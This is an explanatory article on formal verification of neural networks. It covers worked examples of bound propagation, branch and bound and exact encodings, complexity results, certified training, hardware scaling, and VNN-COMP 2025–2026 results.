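# Formal verification of neural networks: how far proofs reach and what evidence must accompany them

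## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formal verification of a neural network uses mathematical proof, usually carried out by a computer, to establish that the network has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Engineers first developed such methods for ordinary software and hardware. Researchers applied them to neural networks because a test covers one input at a time, and a network that issues collision warnings to aircraft will receive inputs that nobody tested. Programs that carry out this verification are called verifiers, and since 2020 their developers have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Thirteen tools took part in the latest edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

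### The network as a function

A feed-forward network, the simplest kind, is a function f that passes a list of numbers x through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector of constants b, and applies a simple function to every resulting number. In verification that function is most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer therefore computes ReLU(Ax + b). Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. An image classifier reads pixel values and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

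Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The terms ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) always add up to x₂, so this network returns exactly the larger of its two inputs. Bollig then keeps the shape and changes the weights:

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

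It is much less clear what g computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it looks like an approximate maximum. Determining whether g approximates the maximum, how closely, and for which inputs is a verification problem.

### The problem and its three outcomes

Write X for the input region and P for the condition on the output. The problem is to decide whether the following statement is true:

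for every x in X, P holds of f(x).

X and P form the specification. P may also refer to x itself. For g, X could be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10, and P could require the output to differ from the larger input by at most 0.85.

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an x in X for which P fails. The input (10, 0) is one, because g(10, 0) = 10.853, which is 0.853 too high. This one input is enough to violate the specification.

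If X is restricted to pairs in which both numbers lie between 5 and 10, the first two neurons always receive a positive number, so their ReLUs change nothing. The third is active when x₁ is larger than x₂ and returns zero otherwise. In each of these two cases g is a linear formula, and a few lines of arithmetic show that its error always lies between −0.006 and 0.032. No counterexample exists, so the specification is proved for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. The competition's specification files describe the conditions a counterexample must meet, so "unsat" (no input meets them) means the specification is proved, and "sat" means it is violated.

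The third outcome is "unknown". Suppose the specification requires g to stay below 12 in the smaller region. This is true, since g never exceeds 10.02 there. But a quick method that finds the highest value of each neuron separately and adds those values gives an upper limit of 15.4. The second neuron peaks when x₁ is low and the third when x₁ is high, so they cannot both reach their highest values at once. The limit is correct, but because it is above 12, the method can neither prove the property nor offer a counterexample. A verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

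A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property it is asked about. The quick method is sound but incomplete. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that a program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, although that answer may be wrong. Definitions vary a little. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine, and a complete verifier to reach a verdict, true or false, in finite time.

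Because a wrong verdict is much worse than none, the competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 10 and "unknown" earns 0. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 specifications and showing that 1,182 were violated.

Those two verdicts require different amounts of trust. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, and when two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the input from the tool that reported a violation. A verdict of "proved" depends on the verifier being correct. For Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal is to require verifiers to supply proofs too.

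### What people specify

Nobody can write down mathematically the obvious specification for an animal classifier, that it should label dogs as dogs and cats as cats. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Specifications therefore describe narrower properties.

The most studied property is local robustness, which means that every input within a distance ε of an example x₀ receives the same class as x₀. Each example needs a separate proof. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests for this property in small image classifiers whose input is 3,072 colour values. Each value may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 levels, which no person would notice. Even counting only images that a file can store, the region can contain 3³⁰⁷² of them, a number with 1,466 digits, so they can't all be tested. A network can be locally robust at an image and still classify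 it wrongly, for example by labelling a cat and every image within ε of it as a dog. For this reason, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) includes in its definition the requirement that the network classify x₀ correctly.

An output-range rule requires a network's output to lie within a given range whenever its inputs lie within given ranges. Collins Aerospace, for example, contributed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings, and some of their specifications are rules of this kind. The input ranges come from knowledge of the machine, whereas local robustness starts from a single recorded example.

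Monotonicity requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output: for all x and x′ in X with x ≤ x′, f(x) ≤ f(x′). Database designers want this property in networks that estimate how many rows a query will return. Because it compares two inputs, a verifier must reason about two runs of the same network. The competition's older file format could not express this, so users merged models into one file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, object that the merged file is not the one people run, and their new version of the format allows several runs in one specification. Some fairness properties also compare two inputs, such as the requirement that two loan applicants who differ only in sex or ethnicity receive the same decision.

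### Proof, test and failure rate

The network g shows how much three kinds of evidence can differ. For pairs between 0 and 10 and a tolerance of 0.85, as before, the specification is false, but the inputs that violate it occupy only about 0.00006% of the region, in the corner next to (10, 0). A test of a thousand random points has a 99.94% chance of finding no violation.

That tester knows for certain that those thousand inputs pass. This is what a test establishes, and on its own it carries no further.

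If the tester drew the points independently and uniformly from the region, the test also gives a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.3% of points drawn that way fail. This guarantee is correct even though (10, 0) fails, but it holds only for that sampling method. An application whose usual inputs are near (10, 0) would encounter the fault frequently, as would an attacker who searched for it.

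The proof for pairs between 5 and 10 shows that no input in that region fails, regardless of who chooses it or how often it occurs. It does not cover points outside the region, such as (10, 0).

Sampling has practical strengths that proof lacks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes certifying AI systems statistically, notes that sampling doesn't require the examiner to see inside the model and that it scales to large modern models. The paper also concedes that the result is only as good as the sampling.

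Even at VNN-COMP, the labels do not distinguish these kinds of evidence. One participating tool, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Another, SobolBox, samples the network, searches for extreme outputs and reports "unsat" if the range of outputs it found contains no violation. Such results are "high-confidence but unsound", according to the tool's own description, but in a results file they carry the same "unsat" label as a proof.

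### Which object the claim is about

A claim about "the network" may refer to any of three objects. The real-valued model is the mathematical function f, computed without rounding. The deployed network is the program that runs, with its number format, order of operations, software and hardware. The system includes the sensors, other programs and other models around the deployed network, and the people who act on the output.

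Szász and colleagues write the deployed network as r(x; θ, E), where θ is the weights and E is everything about the environment in which it runs. On parallel hardware the order of additions can change from run to run, so one input may have several possible outputs, and a property of the deployed network has to hold for all of them. Most verifiers prove properties of f, the network computed in exact arithmetic, and rounding can make r differ from f enough to overturn a verdict.

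The step from verifying a network to verifying the system it controls is larger still. The developers of the verifier CORA distinguish open-loop verification, which checks the outputs a network can produce from a set of inputs, from closed-loop verification, which checks how a moving system behaves under the network's control. Even if a steering network keeps its output within limits on every call, whether the car keeps a safe distance over the next ten seconds also depends on how the car responds and what input the network receives next.

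Language systems raise the same difficulty. The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP uses sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, 30 of them in the version that reaches the verifier. A small network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then sorts the lists into two classes. The verifier tries to prove that this network assigns the right class to every point in a box drawn around the lists for a sentence and its rewordings. The benchmark's designers suggest that a classifier verified in this way could screen inputs for a larger system. The proof would cover only the classifier and the boxes, not the language model that produced the numbers, rewordings that land outside the box, or what the larger system does with sentences that pass.

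### Another use of the word

In work on language models, "verification" can also mean checking that a company renting out access to a model is correctly running the one it advertises. The company may run a cheaper version, or run the right one with a bug. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the provider's output, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), with what a trusted copy would have produced from the same random seed. Because harmless numerical noise also causes small differences, the paper treats the comparison as a hypothesis test. In its experiments, 300 tokens were enough to detect, almost without error, that a provider had compressed the weights to 4 bits.

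A pass is evidence that the output came from the stated weights and settings. It is not evidence that the output is true or harmless, or that the model has any property over any region of inputs. The same is true of the cryptographic version, in which the provider proves mathematically that it carried out the computation correctly, because the proof would be just as valid for a dangerous answer. One such method that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. The two meanings of verification do depend on each other in practice, because a property proved for one set of weights doesn't help a customer whose provider runs another.

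The remaining obstacle is size. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that networks with more than a few million neurons are still a challenge for verifiers. A large language model also generates text in which each token affects the next, rather than choosing one label from a fixed list. For now, a proof about a product built on such a model will therefore most likely cover one part of the product, such as a filter or a single decision. This leaves open what a reader can conclude from the word "verified" when the proof covers only part of a large generative model.

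## How is a property proved for every input, and why does the cost grow so fast?

A network with one input and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand with each of the main methods. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5. It is true because, for each x, one ReLU returns zero and the other returns |x|, so y = |x|, which is at most 1. A verifier, however, has no rule for recognizing absolute values. It has to check the claim from a list of weights, using steps that would also work on a network with a million weights.

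### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with a range. Since x lies in [−1, 1], so does −x. ReLU turns the range [−1, 1] into [0, 1], so h₁ and h₂ both lie in [0, 1], and their sum y lies in [0, 2]. The upper limit is above 1.5, so the method returns "unknown".

The limit is correct, but y can never reach 2, because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Treating the ranges for h₁ and h₂ separately loses the information that both came from the same x.

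This is interval bound propagation (IBP), the simplest kind of bound propagation. In a layer with weights A and constants b, a positive weight passes the upper limit of its input on to the upper limit of the output, and a negative weight passes on the lower limit. Write A⁺ for the matrix A with its negative entries set to zero, and A⁻ for A with its positive entries set to zero. If the layer's inputs lie between l and u, its outputs before the ReLU lie between

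A⁺l + A⁻u + b and A⁺u + A⁻l + b.

Applying ReLU to both limits gives the range for the next layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network a couple of times. This method gave an upper limit of 15.4 for Bollig's network g, whose true maximum on pairs between 5 and 10 is 10.02.

### Linear bounds

A better method keeps x inside the limits. Suppose a ReLU receives a value z between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its graph is flat up to zero and then rises. The straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u) lies on or above the graph, and any line through the origin with a slope λ between 0 and 1 lies on or below it:

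λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line on that range (either zero or z) and needs no approximation.

In the small network l = −1 and u = 1 for both neurons, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the claim is proved.

CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, does the same for a network of any depth. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe it, the calculation runs backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, CROWN writes the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. It then rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs are left. The result is one linear formula,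 and the signs of its coefficients show which corner of the input region gives the highest value. Drawing the lines requires l and u for every hidden neuron, so CROWN has to compute limits for the earlier layers first.

The slope λ can be chosen freely, and the choice affects how tight the limits are. For the lower limit of y, the lower lines give y ≥ (λ₁ − λ₂)x. With slopes 1 and 0, this becomes y ≥ x, which guarantees only that y is at least −1. With equal slopes, it becomes y ≥ 0, which is exact. A refinement called α-CROWN treats every slope as an adjustable number and improves it by gradient steps, the same procedure that trains networks. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so if the adjustment stops early, the limit may be looser but is still valid.

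Linear bounds can still be too loose to prove a property. For g on pairs between 5 and 10, only the third neuron can be either on or off. Its input is 1.03(x₁ − x₂), which lies between −5.15 and 5.15, and its upper line is half that input plus 2.575. Substituting this line for the neuron gives g an upper limit of about 12.5, reached at (10, 10), where the line gives 2.575 but the neuron actually returns zero. This limit is much tighter than 15.4, but the specification requires g to stay below 12, so the answer remains "unknown".

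### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. In the two-ReLU network, the natural split is by the sign of x. If x is between 0 and 1, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y lies between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y again lies between 0 and 1. Interval bounds failed on the whole region, but they prove the claim on each half.

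Branch and bound repeats this step as often as needed. The verifier computes bounds for a case and closes the case if they prove the property for it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, it stops. Otherwise it splits the case in two and adds both halves to the list of open cases. For g, one split on the third neuron is enough, because the upper limit is 10.00 when the neuron is on and 10.02 when it is off, both below 12.

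A tool can split the problem by halving the range of an input, or by treating the on and off states of an undecided ReLU as separate cases. Which is better depends on the network. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks, according to its team's description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Splitting on ReLUs ends once every ReLU is fixed. The network is then a single linear formula on the remaining part of the region, and linear programming (finding the highest value of a linear formula under linear inequalities) settles the case exactly. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic.

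Each split adds a condition that the verifier must use when computing bounds. Suppose some output q satisfies q ≤ x, and the current case assumes x ≤ 0. Maximizing x over its original range [−1, 1] ignores that assumption and gives only q ≤ 1. But −x is never negative in this case, so q ≤ x + β(−x) also holds for any β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives q ≤ 0. β-CROWN attaches a multiplier like β to every split and adjusts it together with the slopes, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case.

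### Exact encodings

Another approach hands the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. SMT solvers (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") look for numbers that satisfy a logical combination of arithmetic conditions. Bollig translates a ReLU with input z and output h into the condition

(z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z > 0 and h = z).

For the small network, the solver receives this condition once with z = x and once with z = −x, together with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = h₁ + h₂ and y > 1.5. The last condition negates the claim, so the solver proves the claim by returning "unsat".

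Every "or" is a choice between two cases, so an SMT solver also branches. Its advantage is that it can record a contradiction and skip every combination that contains it. For example, x > 0 and −x > 0 contradict each other, so in a larger network that contains these two neurons, the solver can skip every combination in which both are on, a quarter of the total. NeuralSAT, which took second place at VNN-COMP 2025, combines this technique with bound propagation.

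Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) uses linear inequalities and switches that may only be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, write out the encoding. With a switch d and an extra variable s, a ReLU with input z between l and u becomes

z = h − s, h ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, h ≤ u(1 − d), s ≤ −l·d.

If d = 0, then s must be 0 and h = z, so the neuron is on. If d = 1, then h must be 0 and z = −s, so the neuron is off. The solver maximises y under these conditions and finds 1.

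Relaxing this encoding so that d can take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only the two end points, gives the same upper line for h₁ as before. The conditions h₁ ≤ 1 − d and s ≤ d give h₁ + s ≤ 1, and since s = h₁ − x, it follows that h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. MILP solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and branch on the switches, so they depend on good values of l and u as much as CROWN does. If the encoding used −10 and 10 in place of −1 and 1, the relaxed problem would only show that y ≤ 10.

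For this reason the methods have largely merged. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation with branch and bound and with cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for every real run of the network but rule out some points of the relaxed problem. On smaller networks it passes the limits from α-CROWN to a MILP solver. Other tools carry different shapes through the layers. CORA, for example, uses zonotopes, which record how neurons vary together and so avoid some of the precision loss of intervals.

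Both exact encodings rely on the ReLU being made of straight pieces, but many networks use smooth curves such as the sigmoid or tanh. Bollig shows that deciding every question in a broad specification language with such functions is equivalent to a problem about the exponential function dating back to Alfred Tarski. Nobody knows whether an algorithm for it exists. Bound propagation is less affected because it only needs two lines that enclose the curve between l and u.

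### Why no known method is always fast

The case splitting looks like something a cleverer algorithm might avoid. Complexity theory gives a strong reason to doubt it.

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's size. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every question in NP. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

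Verification means deciding whether some input in X violates P, where linear inequalities describe both X and P. Guy Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Their certificate was the counterexample itself, which is easy to check by running the network. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in this argument, because a counterexample consists of real numbers and the proof did not show that those numbers are short enough to write down.

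The repair uses a different certificate, the on/off pattern of the ReLUs, which takes one bit per neuron. Given a pattern, the checker replaces each "on" neuron with its input and each "off" neuron with zero, then adds inequalities requiring every neuron's input to have the matching sign. The result is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. For the small network and the pattern (on, off), the program is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x, y > 1.5, which has no solution. The program for (off, on) also has no solution, and the remaining two patterns are possible only at x = 0. By a standard result about linear programs, if a counterexample exists, so does one with reasonably few digits, which also closes the original gap.

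The ReLUs therefore cause the difficulty. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, trying every pattern takes polynomial time, no matter how many inputs the network has.

Showing that the problem is as hard as any in NP takes a translation in the other direction, from a problem already known to be NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange use 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, such as

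(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x and a clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), where a, b and c are its three terms. The clause is 0 if all three terms are 0 and 1 if any term is 1. The output is the sum of the clauses, which is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, so the formula has a solution exactly when the output can reach 3.

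One problem remains. A network also accepts fractions, and setting every input to ½ makes every clause return 1, even in a formula that has no solution. The construction therefore needs a part that rules fractions out:

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½.

This is the two-ReLU network from the start of the section, shifted by a half. It equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero for every input forces each input to be either false or true. The gadget that Katz and colleagues used instead also allowed some fractions, which was another flaw in the 2017 proof.

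A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also solve 3-SAT fast. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that with finite precision and linear specifications the problem is still NP-complete.

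A counterexample is a short certificate that a specification is violated. Proving that no counterexample exists is complete for coNP, the counterpart of NP, as Bollig notes. Researchers do not expect such problems to have short certificates in general, so a proof that covers every case may be very long.

These are statements about the worst case. They don't say that a particular trained network is hard to verify, and many are not.

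### What makes one problem harder than another

In practice, the difficulty depends mostly on the number of undecided ReLUs, meaning those that could be either on or off somewhere in the input region. With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns, which is about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40. Good bounds settle most of these cases in large groups, and many patterns are impossible, but every undecided ReLU that the bounds cannot handle may double the work.

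For a neuron in the first layer it is easy to see what makes it undecided. Suppose it receives the value z₀ on the original example, and every input may change by up to ε. Its value can then move by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of its weights, and the neuron is undecided when

|z₀| < ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

In the formula, the size of the region affects whether neurons are decided. Around x = 0.3, both neurons of the small network are decided and interval bounds are exact when ε = 0.1. With the same weights and ε = 0.5, both neurons are undecided. The size of the region also determines how loose the linear bounds are. If a neuron's input range is symmetric around zero, the upper line lies above the ReLU by up to a quarter of the range's width.

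The sum has one term per input, so a neuron's value can move further when there are more inputs. If a neuron's weights all have size 0.1 and each input can change by 1/255, its value can move by 0.002 with five inputs and by 1.2 with the 3,072 colour values of a small image. The number of inputs also determines whether splitting their ranges is practical. Halving every range once produces 32 boxes for five inputs, more than a billion for 30, and a number with 925 digits for 3,072. This is why input splitting suits small control networks, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, while verifiers of image classifiers mostly split on ReLUs.

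Depth makes this worse because each layer's bounds are computed from those of the layer before. Suppose another neuron in the small network computes ReLU(y − 1.5). Since y is at most 1, this neuron is always off. But interval bounds allow y to reach 2, so the neuron appears able to turn on, and the verifier has to check a case that never occurs.

Looseness can build up even without ReLUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). Applying it twice doubles the original inputs. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the true range after two layers is [−2, 2], but interval bounds give [−4, 4]. After ten layers, the true range is [−32, 32] and the interval bounds are [−1024, 1024].

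Their experiments show the same growth in trained networks. In one setup, they took networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 256 neurons per layer, and replaced some of CROWN's limits for hidden neurons with interval limits. With two layers, where none of the replaced limits were used, the final lower limit did not change. With four layers it was off by up to 5.6, and with six layers by up to 792. All the limits were still correct, but one that is off by hundreds is very unlikely to show which of ten class scores is the highest.

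The number of parameters, by contrast, is a poor guide to difficulty on its own. In one experiment with ε = 0.05 on the six-layer digit network, which takes up 1.5 megabytes, branch and bound had worked through 49,888 subproblems when the experiment stopped after ten rounds. In another experiment, α-CROWN proved a property of an image classifier with 95 megabytes of weights without any splits. A network about sixty times larger can therefore be easier to verify, although these were individual problems with different specifications and don't show which kind of network is easier in general.

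### Training networks that are easier to verify

Because so much depends on the bounds, developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. At each step, adversarial training searches for the permitted change to an example that most increases the network's error, then trains on the altered example. Interval-bound training, the basic form of certified training, computes interval bounds for the whole region around the example and trains against the worst output those bounds allow.

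Suppose both neurons in the two-ReLU network have the same output weight a, so that y = a·h₁ + a·h₂, and the network should learn |x| while keeping y at or below 1.5. It starts at a = 1, where its output is exactly |x|. Adversarial training searches for the worst input and finds x = 1 or x = −1, where y = 1, so it makes no correction. The network stays accurate, but the interval limit stays at 2, so the verifier that needs the least computation still can't prove the property.

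Interval-bound training penalises that limit of 2. The limit equals 2a, so training lowers a from 1 to 0.75, which brings the limit down to 1.5. Interval bounds now prove the property immediately, but at x = 1 the network returns 0.75 instead of the correct answer, 1. The original network already satisfied the specification, so the loss of accuracy made the property easier to prove without making the network safer. Training against the linear limit would have left a at 1, because that limit equals a and was already below 1.5.

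In image classifiers, the same pressure keeps weights small, which leaves fewer ReLUs undecided and keeps the ranges narrow. It also makes the network respond less to the real differences between a cat and a dog. Classifiers trained this way generally get fewer unaltered images right than classifiers trained for accuracy alone. Tighter bounds during training should reduce this loss but slow training, and CORA's developers train with zonotopes on a graphics processor (GPU) for that purpose.

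Adversarial training distorts the network less because it uses only actual inputs. But testing individual inputs cannot prove that a property holds for every input, so the network still needs a verifier after training.

### What more hardware can do

Bound propagation is mostly matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and the cases in branch and bound are independent enough to process in batches. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's ten-round experiment on the digit network, raising the batch size from 512 to 4,096 increased the number of subproblems from 6,236 to 49,888 and peak memory from 212 to 1,537 megabytes.

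That is eight times as much work in the same number of rounds. In the worst case, however, each undecided ReLU doubles the number of subproblems, so solving eight times as many covers only three more undecided ReLUs (2³ = 8). A given hardware speedup therefore raises the limit by only a fixed number of neurons.

Memory is the other constraint, and developers have borrowed a solution from the training of large models, which splits ("shards") a network across several GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two such schemes and tested them on two GPUs. One of these, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the calculation. On a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks, it used interval limits for some hidden neurons to avoid extra communication between the GPUs, and these limits caused the error of up to 792.

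The other scheme, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights across GPUs. Each GPU assembles a layer's full weights just before it needs them and discards them afterwards. For wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34 to 39%. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, so they are no tighter, and the number of cases is the same.

With branching, sharding the weights no longer saved memory, because α-CROWN stores adjustable slopes for each neuron in each subproblem. For the digit network, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, a thousand times as much as the weights, and sharding added about 4 megabytes of overhead per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name sharding the slopes as the next step. This would make room for more subproblems at once, but only tighter bounds can reduce how many there are. In 2025, the α,β-CROWN team reported progress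 on this with a technique that discards already proved parts of a case and tightens the limits on hidden neurons. The team says it cut both the size of the problem and the running time by more than half on one group of problems from the verification of control systems.

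## Which networks and properties are within reach today?

Current verifiers settle most of the questions researchers ask about networks with up to a few million parameters. They also reach networks with more than a hundred million parameters when few inputs can vary or the input region is tiny. The transformers they handle, the type of network behind language models, are mostly very small. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, whose organisers run all the tools under the same rules and publish the result for each problem.

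### How the competition keeps score

A VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. The 2025 edition had 25 benchmarks. The 16 that at least half the participating teams voted for became the regular track, and the other nine became the extended track. Eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew, which left seven in the ranking.

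"Within reach" here means solvable within minutes on one ordinary server. The time limits within one benchmark may add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with many problems must give each one a short limit. safeNLP, a benchmark of sentence classifiers, has 1,080 problems with a limit of 20 seconds each, which adds up to exactly six hours. The limit per problem is 100 seconds for several of the image classifiers and 116 seconds for the collision-avoidance networks. Each team chose one of three rented machines that cost the same, and four of the seven teams picked the one with a 24-gigabyte A10G graphics processor.

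The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark, then rescale them so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 problems therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and a single wrong answer can outweigh all of a tool's correct ones. On the 12-problem benchmark, CORA answered 11 correctly and one incorrectly. The 150-point penalty reduced its total to −40, and its score for the benchmark was zero.

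Kaulen and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score is 1,600:

| Place | Tool | Score | Reported as proved | Reported as violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| 4 | CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 |
| 5 | NNV | 796.4 | 747 | 354 |
| 6 | nnenum | 740.3 | 810 | 786 |
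| 7 | SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,122 | 317 |

SobolBox's "proved" verdicts are based on sampling, and some of NNV's may have only a probabilistic guarantee. The other five tools compute bounds or sets that enclose every possible output, and the leading ones have converged on bound propagation with branch and bound, run on a GPU. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner of every edition of the competition from 2021 to 2025, and it won again in 2026.

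The organisers scored the 2025 results twice, because some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine but not on another. The table shows the strict scores. The second version accepted counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth, which changed the ranking on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of image classifiers. Under the strict rule, NNV came first there and received credit for proving 190 of 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN received credit for finding violations in 29 of the same 200. At least 19 problems must therefore have earned points for both answers. The second version counted 19 of NNV's verdicts as wrong and moved it to last place.

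Something similar happened on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 problems. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these false specifications as proved, and CORA reported 18. The strict rule gave both tools points for these results, while the second version penalised all 30. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues say they will consider judging results against known answers in future.

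The per-benchmark results in their appendix add up to 2,699 problems in the regular track. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of them, or 95%. The safeNLP benchmark contains 40% of the problems, and without it α,β-CROWN's share falls to 92%. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled 606 of 749 problems, or 81%.

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the main track at the July 2026 edition in Lisbon, according to figures from Ladner and colleagues. The two editions used different sets of problems, so the change from 95% doesn't show a decline. The 2025 report mentioned a fixed set of scored benchmarks for measuring progress from year to year only as an idea for the future.

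### What the tools settled

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results in 2025 for a range of networks. "Inputs" is the number of input values the network takes, except for VGG-16, where it is the largest number of input values that can vary in any one problem.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Specification | Settled | Proved / violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Rules about the advisory for ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 | 139 / 47 |
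| Cersyve, safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Safety conditions at every state in a bounded space | 12 of 12 | 6 / 6 |
| LSNC-ReLU, stability of a drone | 275 | 6 | Stability condition on part of the state space | 80 of 80 | 68 / 12 |
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness | 129 of 200 | 100 / 29 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness | 175 of 200 | 137 / 38 |
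| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, changes up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 | 125 / 0 |
| VGG-16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Same class after changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 | 17 / 1 |
| cGAN, image generator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Generated image matches the requested distance | 21 of 21 | 9 / 12 |

The ACAS Xu networks show how far the field has come. The 45 networks each have 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. They take five numbers describing the situation of two aircraft and return a score for each of five advisories, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. One of the ten properties requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the intruder is far away and much slower. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification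 runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds, and nnenum, which doesn't need a GPU, took less than four seconds on many of them.

A quarter of those specifications turned out to be false, so "settled" does not mean "verified". On some benchmarks with high percentages, the tools proved none of the specifications. An aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million input values has six problems, and both tools that produced results settled all six by finding counterexamples. α,β-CROWN also settled 43 of 45 problems about binarised traffic-sign classifiers, all by finding counterexamples. On the CORA benchmark of small image classifiers, it proved 22 specifications and found violations of 131.

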